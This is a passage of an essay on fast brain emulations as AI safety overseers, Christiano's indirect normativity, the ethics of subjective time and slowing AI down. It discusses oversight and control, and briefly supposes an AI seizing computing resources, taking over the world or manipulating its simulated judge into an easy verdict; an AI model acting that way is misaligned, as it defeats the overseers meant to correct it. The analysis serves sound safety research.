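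Other critics accepted that ems might come first, but thought the ems would invent better AI within hours. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson sets out their calculation, in which a million researchers, each a hundred times as good as the average and running at a million times human speed, replace a thousand average ones. If progress rose in proportion, it would be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of research would take a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that a million such ems would cost at least as much as a trillion at human speed, so the em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. He expected that economy to double about ten times before ordinary AI caught up, which would be long enough for ems to experience ten subjective centuries.

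Hanson also argued that research has diminishing returns, and that where economists have measured it, progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that rate three centuries of research would still take only about eight hours. His case for a long era of ems therefore depends mostly on the cost of speed.

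A reader of Overcoming Bias raised a more basic doubt about whether a copied brain would work properly at another speed, since its behaviour may depend heavily on the timing of its inputs. In virtual reality this need not be a problem, because the computer can speed up the surroundings along with the brain. But it could be a problem for an em that has to deal with slower people in real time, since nobody knows how a human mind would cope with such long waits.

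Part of Alexander's worry about the value of an em society is that employers could control the reward centres of their workers' brains and produce workers who never want to think about anything except the task in hand. Hanson answered that such workers would not be the most productive, since breaks improve performance and a wandering mind sometimes finds hidden problems and opportunities. This gives a firm a reason to keep its staff thoughtful about the work, but it doesn't give a dishonest boss a reason to want staff who might notice what the boss is doing.

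## Fast emulations as safety researchers and overseers

Hanson expects emulations to run fast because employers would find it profitable. Some people who worry about advanced AI would like to make fast emulations so that safety research and oversight could keep pace with AI systems. They would scan a few trustworthy people, run the copies at many times human speed and set them to work on making AI safe. If this worked, overseers would become faster relative to AI systems without anyone having to slow those systems down.

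### Emulations first, AI second

Anna Salamon made the argument simply in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She described a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, in which the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader learns to make emulations first and can run them at 1,000 times human speed, those four years become 4,000 years to design safety measures.

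Salamon also thought fast researchers would benefit from "subjectively slower computers". For a researcher running 1,000 times faster than real time, a computer does only a thousandth as much work per subjective hour, so an AI program under test would change less between inspections. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon added that fast researchers would have plenty of time to think but comparatively little computing power, which would push them towards designs they understood and away from brute-force ones.

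Bostrom considered the same order of events in a later chapter of *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 27* summarises. If emulations came first, the world would go through two transitions, first to emulations and then to AI. He expected the second to be less explosive than a direct jump to AI, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast. An AI running at 1,000 times human speed would have a 1,000-fold speed advantage over human overseers, but none over emulations running at the same speed. Bostrom also thought control would be easier if the overseers' minds differed less from the AI's, and that the group leading in emulation might develop AI without much interference from rivals.

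Bostrom had doubts about nearly all of this. People understand how humans behave, but they would know much less about a modified emulation, and engineers can design an AI to be understood. Emulations might inherit human values, but a copy could be accurate enough to do a job without preserving the original person's values, and humans are often not very nice. Research on emulation might also lead to *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows from the brain without copying any particular person's, and he thought this would probably be bad. He concluded that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but that the overall effect is unclear once the risk of the second transition is included.

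An example with invented numbers shows why the second transition matters so much. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the transition to emulations carries 8%. Emulations then reduce the total risk only if the later transition to AI carries less than about 13%, so the fast overseers would have to cut the risk from AI by more than a third just to offset the risk of creating them.

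### An uploading plan and its critics

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting in Oxfordshire where the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple presented a plan for producing human uploads, or emulations. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might do so before 2040, given unlimited funding. The organisers thought that developing emulation sooner could make AI safer only if AGI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could greatly speed up its development, and the effort didn't create new risks.

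The plan starts with a dead, preserved brain. Technicians would slice it and swell the tissue elevenfold in each direction so that ordinary light microscopes could see its synapses. They would attach fluorescent labels to the proteins in the neurons' membranes, because these proteins determine how a neuron responds to a signal. Researchers would also record the activity of organoids, small clumps of living human neurons, and then scan the same clumps. Software trained on both the recordings and the scans would learn to predict activity from a scan.

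In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the LessWrong user jacobjacob hosted a discussion of the plan with Dalrymple, Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. The plan appealed to jacobjacob because it would be enough to run safety researchers faster, without having to make them more productive.

Most of the discussion was about the scan. Dalrymple thought there was about a 70% chance that labelling the membrane proteins would be an obstacle. He also calculated that the swollen brain would fill 1.9 cubic metres and that imaging it in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. X-rays from particle accelerators might image it for $3 billion, but they can distinguish very few labels, so this would work only if researchers could infer the proteins from the shapes of the neurons.

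Another speaker was more worried about the research process. If a simulation disagreed with the living tissue, the cause might be an error in the simulation, the scan or the recording, or a biological process that nobody had thought to measure. Sandberg suggested that researchers practise by taking an artificial network whose function they already understood, disguising it as brain tissue, simulating a scan of it and trying to recover the original. Thiergart doubted that success with small pieces would carry over to a whole brain, since a piece cut off from the rest may lack signals it needs to behave normally.

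In the comments, readers questioned what the uploads would be able to do, since a scan that captures how neurons fire may not capture how learning changes them. Dalrymple agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. One reader wondered whether a mathematics olympiad medallist uploaded just before the exam could still solve the problems. Another replied that the medallist had done most of the figuring out during months of practice, and that an upload that couldn't do the same in a new field would be of little use.

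The inability to form memories is a serious problem for anyone who wants uploads for their speed. Extra speed is most valuable for long chains of thought, and a mind that can't form memories can't build a long chain unless it writes everything down and rereads it. Dalrymple mentioned one possible solution, *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that people can split hard problems into small pieces and solve each without remembering the others. But if that is true, ordinary people working in parallel can solve many of the pieces too, which weakens the case for speed.

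Readers also disagreed about whether time is what safety research lacks. One thought that a community of today's researchers with a hundred years could probably make AI safe, if it is possible at all. Another guessed that they would choose a plausible-sounding non-solution and that everyone would die at the end of the hundred years. If the second reader is right, researchers who ran faster would make the same mistake sooner. Dalrymple didn't think the plan would save the world even if uploads could learn, and said this was partly why he was no longer pursuing it.

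### Which work speed helps

Suppose speed does help with thinking. A research project also includes work that no amount of fast thinking can hurry, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole project. If thinking makes up a fraction *p* of the time a project takes at human speed, and the thinkers run at speed factor *s*, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

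If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time, doing the thinking a thousand times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 10. A ten-year project would take about one year, nearly all of it spent on the 10% of the work that didn't speed up.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speedup at factor 5 | At factor 1,000 | At factor 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
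| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 91 | 100 |

By the same calculation, if a tenth of the safety work has to happen at the world's own pace, a four-year lead would yield about 40 years of ordinary research rather than Salamon's 4,000. That would still be a big advantage, but researchers running at only ten times human speed would get about 21 years from the same lead.

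How much of the work is thinking depends on the research. Someone proving a theorem about AI systems or looking for a hole in a safety argument needs little from the outside world, but someone who trains a model to see how it behaves has to wait for the computers. A training run that takes 30 clock days lasts 150 subjective days for a researcher at factor 5 and 82 years for one at factor 1,000. Salamon's slow computers therefore help fast researchers watch a dangerous system, but also make them wait longer in subjective time for the results of their experiments.

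Gwern Branwen's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* looks at what happens when thinkers have speed and nothing else. It borrows a room from the Japanese cartoon Dragon Ball Z, in which two people live through a year while one day passes outside. The door opens only once a day, so nothing can go in or out during that year. Branwen finds surprisingly few uses for the room. A researcher whose hard drive fails in the first week loses the year, and one who needs a single fact from a colleague can't ask. With nobody outside to criticise their work, a team can easily follow a bad idea for months. The occupants also age a year in a day, so someone who used the room to earn a dozen doctorates would come out middle-aged.

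Most of the remaining uses involve a race. A hedge fund might pay millions to send in its analysts for a year and have their results the next day. Other uses require no thinking, such as ageing cheese or testing whether a clock built to last 10,000 years will do so. The clock test would take about 27 years outside.

Branwen argues that people who doubt the value of fast emulations are often picturing someone in this chamber. An emulation would be better off. It could use the internet, although a page that loads in a second would take six minutes at the chamber's speed, and it could switch to another task or slow itself down while it waited. It would use ordinary power stations and factories, would not age, and could be modified or copied in ways that a person can't. These differences remove most of the disadvantages of isolation, but some of the waiting remains. An emulated researcher could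 email a human colleague and work on something else, but it would have to wait if all its other work depended on the answer.

In a footnote, Branwen uses Amdahl's law to explain why people might abandon human oversight. When a person and a program share a job, speeding up the program brings the total time closer to the time the person takes. Suppose an AI agent finishes a task in a minute and a human takes an hour to approve it. Making the agent ten times faster saves 54 seconds, while dropping the approval saves an hour. An emulated reviewer running at five times human speed would cut the approval to 12 minutes, so the agent's owner would be less tempted to drop it.

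### How fast an emulation could run

The time chamber's factor of 365 is arbitrary, and Hanson's range extends to a million. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, gives a much lower figure. Its pseudonymous author worked with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote most of the appendices, where the hardware estimate is detailed. The memo takes its basic quantities from Zanichelli and colleagues.

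A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. If a program updates all of them 10,000 times per simulated second, running at human speed takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second, which would require about 200,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Fetching all that data from memory would require even more chips. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so for nearly all of these updates, no signal would have arrived. A program could instead update each synapse only when a signal reached it.

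With that improvement, the hard part is storing the brain. The state of the synapses takes up three to five petabytes, and each H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The memo estimates 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 as its central figure. This may be optimistic. Dividing the total storage by the memory per chip gives about 37,000 to 62,000, so the central figure seems to depend on compressing the data further. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 per hour of clock time. That cost is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. A reader of the davidad discussion had estimated 1.2 million chips of an older type by scaling up from a guess about GPT-4's hardware.

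The maximum speed depends on how long the chips take to complete each step. Each step simulates 100 microseconds of brain activity, and all the chips have to finish one step and exchange their results before any can begin the next. They have 100 microseconds per step at human speed, and 100/*s* microseconds at speed factor *s*. Each of the 20,000 chips simulates 4.3 million neurons, and computing their activity takes about 11 microseconds per step.

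| Speed factor | Time available per step | Left after calculating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | none |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | none |

At a speedup factor of 5, the remaining 9 microseconds have to cover the signals arriving at synapses and all the communication between chips. According to the memo, this is just about possible. At a factor of 10, the chips would run out of time before sending anything. At a factor of 100, a whole step would last about as long as one message's round trip across the network.

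The owner could buy more chips and give each one fewer neurons, but Amdahl's law limits the gain in the emulation's speed, just as it limits the gain in its work. Suppose the 9 microseconds are all communication and don't shrink. Doubling the number of chips cuts the calculation to 5.5 microseconds, so a step takes 14.5 and the speed factor rises to about 7. Twice the money buys about 40% more speed. With unlimited chips, the factor would still be only 11.

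Hanson expected cost to stay proportional to speed over a far wider range, but he was thinking of purpose-built future hardware, while djbinder considers chips designed for AI. The estimate therefore doesn't rule out very fast emulations, but it is a reason not to count on them in the next few years.

Even five times real time is far beyond what anyone has done. The memo cites a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, which ran at about 1/120 of real time. At that speed, it would simulate 18 hours of brain activity in 90 days. Reaching five times real time would require a 600-fold speedup, with more detailed neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise count the connections between chips, along with memory, as the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

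Simulations are still getting bigger. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, more than half the number in a human brain, on the LineShine supercomputer. But a bigger simulation isn't necessarily faster, and speed matters at least as much as size for oversight.

### What ninety days of fast thinking would cost

Suppose a company plans to release an AI system in 90 days and wants an emulated expert to examine it first. The expert runs at five times real-time speed on 20,000 chips. Ninety clock days contain 2,160 hours, so the expert gets 10,800 subjective hours, or 450 days. At $40,000 per clock hour, the run costs about $86 million, or $8,000 per subjective hour.

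The memo estimates that a senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour, a fortieth of the emulation's hourly cost. The real gap is probably wider, because the 10,800 hours include the expert's nights and weekends. An emulation that worked a 40-hour week would do about 2,600 hours of work in the same 450 days, at more than $33,000 an hour. Salamon suggested saving an emulation at a moment of peak productivity and restarting it from there when it tires, which would avoid the need for rest. But a restarted emulation forgets everything it learned after the save, so this wouldn't work for an expert who is halfway through examining an AI system.

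The same $86 million would pay for 432,000 hours of human work at $200 an hour, enough to employ about 840 people full time for the 90 days. If the job is to read a million unrelated records of what the AI system did, the company should hire people.

Hiring more people doesn't help with serial work. Suppose one expert would need 2,000 working hours to understand a single long argument that the system is safe. The emulation finishes before the release, but an ordinary expert working full time gets through only about 510 hours by then, and so does each of 840 experts working separately.

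People working in shifts could do long serial jobs more cheaply, though. A relay of experts, each taking over where the last one stopped, could keep a single line of thought going for all 2,160 hours, only about a sixth fewer than the emulation would manage with normal rest. The relay would lose time at every handover, and nobody in it would have the whole argument in their head. At factor 5, then, the emulation's main advantage is that one mind does all the thinking. That could be worth a lot when the danger is a contradiction between two distant parts of the argument, but few tasks would justify spending $86 million on it. No relay could match an emulation running at factor 1,000.

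The supply of emulations would also be limited. The memo estimates that 1% of the world's AI chips could run about 20 emulations in 2026 and 50 in 2027. Twenty emulations running at five times real time would do as much thinking as 100 people working without breaks. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so a company that wanted a lot of fast checking would have a strong reason to use AI. The case for using an emulation therefore depends on its being more trustworthy than the AI.

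### Whether the copy would be trustworthy

djbinder doubts that it would be. To run for more than a few minutes as a normal person, an emulation needs the rules by which a brain changes as it learns, and these seem to be delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, sedatives can stop them forming memories, and a difference in one gene measurably affects how they think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble its original after years on some unknown drug. The memo considers it quite possible that uploading would produce someone who was in effect drunk or insane.

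Speed makes this harder to manage. In an emulation running at factor 5, an error that grows with subjective time shows up five times sooner in calendar time, and the people responsible for the emulation oversee it at a relative speed of only 0.2. The company in the example would have 90 calendar days to notice a change that developed in its expert over 450 subjective days.

Choosing whom to scan is another difficulty. Because scanning would destroy the brain, one reader of the davidad discussion expected only very unusual people to volunteer, some of them perhaps fanatics. Others answered that people have always accepted terrible odds for causes they believed in, and that someone with a few weeks to live would have little to lose. There might be enough volunteers, but the project needs first-rate researchers whom the rest of the world is willing to trust.

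Supporters reply that people know far more about human minds than about AI. One speaker in the *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* discussion argued that human minds usually go wrong in human ways, which other people can recognise. Researchers could also check whether an emulation gave its answers for the same reasons as a biological brain. Thiergart made a related point about a possible shortcut, an AI trained to imitate recordings of brain activity. Such an AI might seem human but still behave unpredictably in new situations, whereas living people provide some evidence of how a faithful copy would behave.

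Salamon added that an emulation is much easier to test than a person. Its operators could restart it repeatedly from the same saved state, watch how it behaved in different situations, and give it only roles in which it had proved reliable. She accepted that moral objections might rule this out, and they may well do so, since each test would put something very like a person through an ordeal and then erase it.

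The memo answers that AI has most of these advantages too. Developers can restart a language model as often as they like, they can see more of what goes on inside it, and they will have spent far more effort on testing it. This reply is fair about testing but less convincing about motives, because being able to inspect a system doesn't guarantee that it wants what its overseers want. A faithful copy of a decent person would start with a decent person's motives, but nobody yet knows how to check whether a copy is faithful.

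### Whether it would arrive in time

Estimates of when human emulation might become possible are decades apart. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome told the Foresight Institute workshop in 2023 that someone might upload a human brain within five years, with a scan costing less than $100 million. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. Schons allows that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. Nobody had emulated even a fly by late 2026, so Schons's dates look much more plausible than McIntyre's.

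AGI will probably come first, in which case it could help to make the emulations. Salamon herself suggested that a partly controlled AGI might produce emulations, which would then design a better AGI. But the memo estimates that even a superintelligent AI would need at least six months and probably more than a year to create emulations. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, somebody has to scan a mouse and check the result, and preparing and scanning a human brain takes months more. Faster thinking can't speed up the chemistry, so Amdahl's law sharply limits how much a faster mind could shorten the project.

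Trying to bring emulation forward could also backfire. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished emulation would be a great help, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would mostly give AI developers new ideas. In a reply on LessWrong, one reader agreed about emulation research in general but thought mapping the brain's wiring would do more good than harm. The memo finds both the danger and the benefit small, estimating that $100 million spent on emulation would speed up AI by about a day and bring emulations forward by about nine days.

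In the memo's most favourable scenario, governments recognise the danger and halt AI development worldwide for long enough that someone can build emulations and put them to work. Supporters can reasonably answer that a halt would be more useful if it produced better overseers before it ended. But on this estimate AI development would have to pause until the emulations were ready, and supporters had hoped that fast emulations would let safety work keep up without slowing AI development.

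## Giving one simulated person centuries to decide

Plans for fast emulations depend on brain scans and hardware that nobody has yet. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to get the benefit of a very long deliberation without running one. He defined an AI's goal as whatever a simulated person would settle on after thinking for as long as they wanted. The AI would act on its best estimate of that conclusion.

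Bostrom calls this kind of approach *indirect normativity*. Developers specify a process for working out what is good instead of trying to write down the answer. The approach is a response to the value-loading problem, which *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes as getting a computer to do something that people don't agree they know how to do, such as act ethically. Christiano presented his proposal as the first precisely stated goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution.

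### Defining the goal

Developers first record a large amount of data about one reasonably intelligent person's brain. They then define a model of that person, *H*, as the simplest program an exhaustive search would find that accounts for the data. Nobody carries out the search, because the definition only has to pick out one program, just as "the smallest prime number above a trillion trillion" picks out one number before anybody has found it.

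The developers also define an imaginary setting in which *H* has a computer of unlimited power. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal on LessWrong, one reader compared this to being locked in a box for life with a moral question. Christiano replied that it would be much better than that, because *H* could build an extremely pleasant place to work and create a community of colleagues, such as copies of itself or emulations of other people. They could spend centuries deciding what the AI should do.

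At the end, *H* outputs a number, *U*, and the AI's goal is to make *U* as high as possible. Although a fixed definition determines *U*, the AI can still affect it, because *H* has enough computing power to simulate the AI and can choose *U* based on how the AI behaves. If *H* and its colleagues would prefer a different kind of AI, they can reserve high values of *U* for an AI that replaces itself with that kind.

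### Why nobody has to run the simulation

The AI can pursue this goal without running the simulation if it can reason about how the deliberation would turn out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses prime numbers to explain the difference between defining a quantity and computing it. The number of primes with at most 1,000 digits is exactly defined, and although no computer could count them one by one, a standard formula puts the total at about 4.3 × 10⁹⁹⁶. Similarly, an AI could be confident that torturing people would make *U* low, since anyone who knows people would expect *H* to disapprove. It could start with a few such judgements and learn more by watching people and asking them questions.

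This is close to the most extreme speed possible, because the judge has unlimited subjective time and the deliberation takes no clock time. The drawback is that the AI acts on a prediction of the verdict, and nobody ever hears the actual verdict.

One commenter invented a case in which the prediction fails. Suppose the developers replace the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition can include a search for the data that match the hash, so it still picks out the same *H* and the same *U*. But an AI with no other evidence couldn't work out that torture was bad, because it couldn't tell what sort of mind *H* was. It would need other evidence that the formula describes a human, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it will find any.

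Other readers worried about what the AI would do before it understood its goal. If it couldn't predict *H* well, it might run the simulation after all and seize whatever resources the calculation needed. Another commenter offered the modest reassurance that an AI clever enough to see a reason for taking over the world would probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything.

The AI might also influence *H*. If *H* simulates the AI, the AI's behaviour inside the simulation could persuade *H* to output a number that is easy to make high. This reverses Vinge's example, because the judge is now in the box and has to keep the AI out. Readers suggested that *H* should take no input from outside and avoid simulating the AI until it understood how to do so safely.

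### What centuries of thought do to a judge

Even a perfect prediction would be little use if the centuries had ruined *H*'s judgement. The reader who imagined the box thought its occupant might become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Pleasant surroundings would help with the resentment, but someone with complete control of their environment might be tempted to create an attractive companion, then move on to stronger pleasures and put off the question for ever. *H* would also realise that it was hypothetical. Christiano admitted that this discovery would change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter.

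In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, gives a more general reason to expect trouble. Machine-learning systems often fail after a *distributional shift*, when they meet situations unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason why human values wouldn't have the same weakness. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes Dai comparing a human to a badly designed AI, "full of security holes", that has passed safety tests on only a very narrow range of inputs. Those tests are ordinary lives, in which people have less than about a century, limited power, and plenty of others around them who can object. Someone who has behaved decently for fifty years under those conditions may not keep doing so over five hundred years with an unlimited computer.

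Some of the changes in *H*'s values would be improvements, and there would be no point in giving *H* centuries if its opinions had to stay the same. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, note that the ancient Greeks thought slavery was acceptable and we don't. A Greek who watched that change happen might have called it corruption. Ideally, *H* would change its mind for good reasons and not because of boredom, flattery or accident. But perhaps only the later *H*, whose judgement is in doubt, could follow all the reasons.

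Whether a longer deliberation is more dangerous depends on how often *H* corrects its mistakes. Suppose that in each subjective year *H* has a probability *e* of acquiring a serious error, and a probability *c* of getting rid of one it already has. In the long run, the probability that *H* is in error approaches

*e* / (*e* + *c*)

If *e*, the yearly chance of going wrong, is 0.1% and *H* never corrects anything, the chance that *H* has gone wrong is about 4% after 40 years and 63% after 1,000, and keeps rising towards certainty. If *c*, the yearly chance of correcting an error, is 10%, the chance that *H* has gone wrong never rises above about 1%, however long *H* thinks. These numbers are invented, and real errors may make themselves harder to correct, since someone with bad values may stop wanting to improve them. But the calculation suggests that a good way of correcting mistakes would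 matter more than a shorter deliberation.

Isolation would make *H*'s mistakes harder to correct because, like the team in Branwen's time chamber, *H* would have no outside critics. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes how human cultures developed new ideas far faster than they could share them when messages took months to cross a continent, so their beliefs grew apart and their languages split into dialects. A very fast emulation would have a similar problem because it would have to wait so long for replies, and *H* would never get any.

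*H* would also run short of evidence. Sandberg (2018) warns in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that faster decisions may be no better, because they may rest on little data. *H* could simulate whole worlds to learn more, but it would choose which worlds to simulate and what to look at, so its existing assumptions would influence what it found.

### Groups, restarts and comparisons

Christiano's community would provide some correction, because colleagues can notice each other's mistakes, but *H* would have to set it up alone. One commenter thought this far too hard for a single person, who would need to create the other members, organise them into a productive society and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own. *H* would probably also pick colleagues it agreed with. And a whole community can drift together, as isolated cultures have done.

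Restarting from a saved state, which Salamon suggested as a remedy for tiredness, would also limit drift. Each copy of *H* could work for a year, write notes and stop, and a fresh copy would then take over. No copy would live more than a year past the saved state, so boredom and slow changes of character couldn't build up over the centuries, though mistakes in the notes could. By the 500th year the notes might fill a library, and a fresh copy that tried to check them all would have no time for new work. It could at least read the latest conclusion and report whether that conclusion seemed monstrous. If so, the copy might have caught an error, or it might be in the same position as the ancient Greek.

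Comparing copies that have had no contact is best at catching accidents. If ten copies think for a century and nine agree, something has probably gone wrong with the tenth. But copies share their blind spots, and if all ten make the same mistake, their agreement will make the mistake more convincing. If all ten disagree, the comparison shows that the outcome depends on chance but gives no way to choose among their answers. One reader of Christiano's proposal expected *H* to be unpredictable in this way, because its first decisions about its surroundings would influence all the later ones.

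The same reader hoped that someone could test such a process before relying on it. A test lasting a few subjective years wouldn't reveal much about the later centuries. A full test would mean running an actual emulation for the whole time, so somebody might have to live through centuries that were meant to be hypothetical. The same could happen if an AI could predict *H* only by simulating *H* in detail. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, use the term "mind crime" for an AI's abuse of conscious beings that it creates within its own mind, and suggest that regulators may have to look for it there.

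### How long a minute of distress lasts

Bostrom and Yudkowsky formulated, but did not argue for, a principle for minds that run at unusual speeds. When the length of an experience matters morally, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". At 1,000 times human speed, one clock minute of distress lasts 1,000 subjective minutes, or nearly 17 hours. A guard who checked on such a mind once a minute would leave it alone for most of a subjective day between checks. They also ask how long a four-year prison sentence should last for a fast emulation. At the same speed, a sentence of four clock years would last 4,000 subjective years, while a sentence of four subjective years would end after about a day and a half of clock time.

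Bostrom and Shulman tentatively agree, proposing that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. *The Subjective Experience of Time*, which is mainly about animals, gives a reason for counting experience this way. A mind with a faster rate of experience has more moments of pain in a given period of clock time, and on most theories of welfare, what matters is what the experience is like for the one who has it.

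Mogensen doubts that felt duration matters in itself. On one theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. Mogensen finds this plausible but asks why dividing a pain into more frames should make it worse. It might if each frame were a short burst of pain followed by an unconscious gap, because a faster mind could fit more bursts into the same minute. But if a burst lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap lasts *y*, closing all the gaps makes the pain at most 1 + *y*/*x* times as bad, or twice as bad if bursts and gaps are equally long. For the pain to become 1,000 times as bad, people would have to be unconscious for 99.9% of an ordinary painful minute. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

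Many people find the subjective measure obvious when they think about simulations. In Mogensen's example, tiny probes record the brain activity of a woman named Simone throughout her life. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her life several times, once in less than an hour and once over decades. Each simulated Simone has the same experiences and can't tell how fast she is running, so it seems her pains must be equally bad every time.

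Mogensen replies that two pains can be indistinguishable from the inside without being equally bad. A mind with almost no memory might feel a constant pain for one second, while a similar mind feels the same pain for two. We can pair each instant *t* of the shorter pain with the instant 2*t* of the longer one, and neither mind could tell the paired instants apart. Yet the two-second pain is surely worse. A defender of subjective time can agree, because if the two minds run at the same speed, the second does twice as much processing, so its pain is also longer by the subjective measure.

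A commenter on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of the paper, raised a harder problem. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between steps without slowing the signals themselves, and the commenter thought this wait mattered no more than a period of unconsciousness. If technicians paused an emulation in the middle of a headache and restarted it the next morning, few people would say the headache had lasted all night. Running an emulation at a thousandth of human speed may just mean pausing it briefly many times, and it is hard to see why many short pauses should prolong a headache if one long pause doesn't.

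Mogensen suggests a possible answer, that experience may hold its content between updates, as a liquid crystal display does. The headache would then continue through the short waits, but this leaves unexplained why it stops during a long one. For minds that run on computers, this objection is a strong reason to prefer the subjective measure.

The choice matters to anyone who controls a mind's speed.

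| Event | Subjective time | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| One clock minute of distress at factor 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1 minute |
| One subjective minute of distress at factor 0.001 | 1 minute | 16 hours 40 minutes |

If the badness of pain depends on how long it lasts in clock time, slowing down a mind that has to go through something painful makes the pain worse, and it is kindest to run that mind as fast as possible. If subjective time matters instead, speed doesn't change how bad the episode is, but a fast mind needs help much sooner in clock time.

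Even if we are unsure which of the two measures is right, a fast mind's distress still carries a lot of weight. *The Subjective Experience of Time* estimates a 70% chance that animal species differ in their experience of time in ways that matter morally, while Mogensen thinks 10 to 30% is more plausible. If we apply the lowest figure, 10%, to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed and average over the two possibilities, a clock minute of its distress would be as bad as about 100 minutes of a human's.

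### What a slowed or paused mind loses

A mind running slowly experiences its thoughts at their usual pace, and the rest of the world seems to move faster. An emulation that runs at a tenth of human speed for ten years of real time experiences one year, while its friends age ten.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, argued that this could be a serious loss. Friendships and many rights depend on dealing with other people and institutions, which may be impossible if events go by too quickly. Sandberg concluded that emulated people would need access to real-time interaction to enjoy human rights. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a Sandberg talk, calls this a question of "time-rate rights".

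In *Random Rights Are Bad*, Hanson objected that such a right could do more harm than good. Slow emulations are cheap to run, so if every emulation had to run in real time, many would never exist. He added that Sandberg's reasoning would also forbid people today to live in remote places. Readers replied that people may choose to live in such places but nobody may force them to, and that emulations could likewise waive the right.

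This answer seems correct, and it makes consent central. An emulation that slows itself down to save money has lost much less than one whose overseers slow it down to keep control. But consent is not always enough. Bostrom and Shulman warn that developers could engineer consent by designing minds that are unusually willing to agree.

A paused mind can't suffer during the pause, but it can miss things it cared about. A parent who wanted to watch a daughter grow up loses that chance if others pause them for twenty years, even though the twenty years feel like nothing. Bostrom (2006), in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, argues that the weight of a desire depends on how long it lasts in subjective time, and that desires which exist only while someone is unconscious have no weight. On this view, the parent's desire would gain no weight during the twenty years, but that wouldn't excuse the pause,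 because the parent had the desire before it began.

If nobody ever restarts a paused mind, its fate is hard to distinguish from death. Sandberg pointed out that if it is wrong to switch off a sick person, it is also wrong to switch off an equally sick emulation, and researchers could end up maintaining many "patients" with no prospect of a cure. Storing them would cost less than running them. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, asked whether stored emulations might demand a right to be run from time to time.

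Bostrom and Shulman think storage could also help reconcile safety with fairness. People who restrict a dangerous AI to protect the public may owe it compensation, and they could save a copy of its state so they can provide it once the danger has passed. Bostrom and Shulman also compare emulating a human to recovery from a coma, so on their view a long gap in consciousness need not end a life. A pause could then be one of the gentler ways to restrain a mind, provided that somebody eventually ends it, but the paused mind can't make anyone restart it and won't know if nobody does.

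## Slowing the AI itself: from slow hardware to a StarCraft test

Overseers could slow an AI down instead of pausing it. Bostrom considered this in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* as one form of *stunting*, which means limiting an AI's intellectual abilities or its access to information. His examples include running an AI on slow hardware or hardware with little memory, and giving it data about only one narrow subject.

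Bostrom thought stunting faced a dilemma, because an AI stunted too little may still be clever enough to make itself cleverer, while one stunted too much becomes "just another piece of dumb software". Even a safely stunted AI would leave the larger danger in place, since somebody else could build an unrestricted one a little later. He did see a use for slow hardware during development, when it could limit how quickly an AI improves and let researchers test it at several levels below full power.

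Other kinds of stunting, such as giving an AI too little memory or knowledge, will probably make it think less well, but an AI on slow hardware can have exactly the same thoughts over a longer period. Developers might therefore avoid Bostrom's dilemma by slowing an AI without reducing its ability.

### An AI made of slow materials

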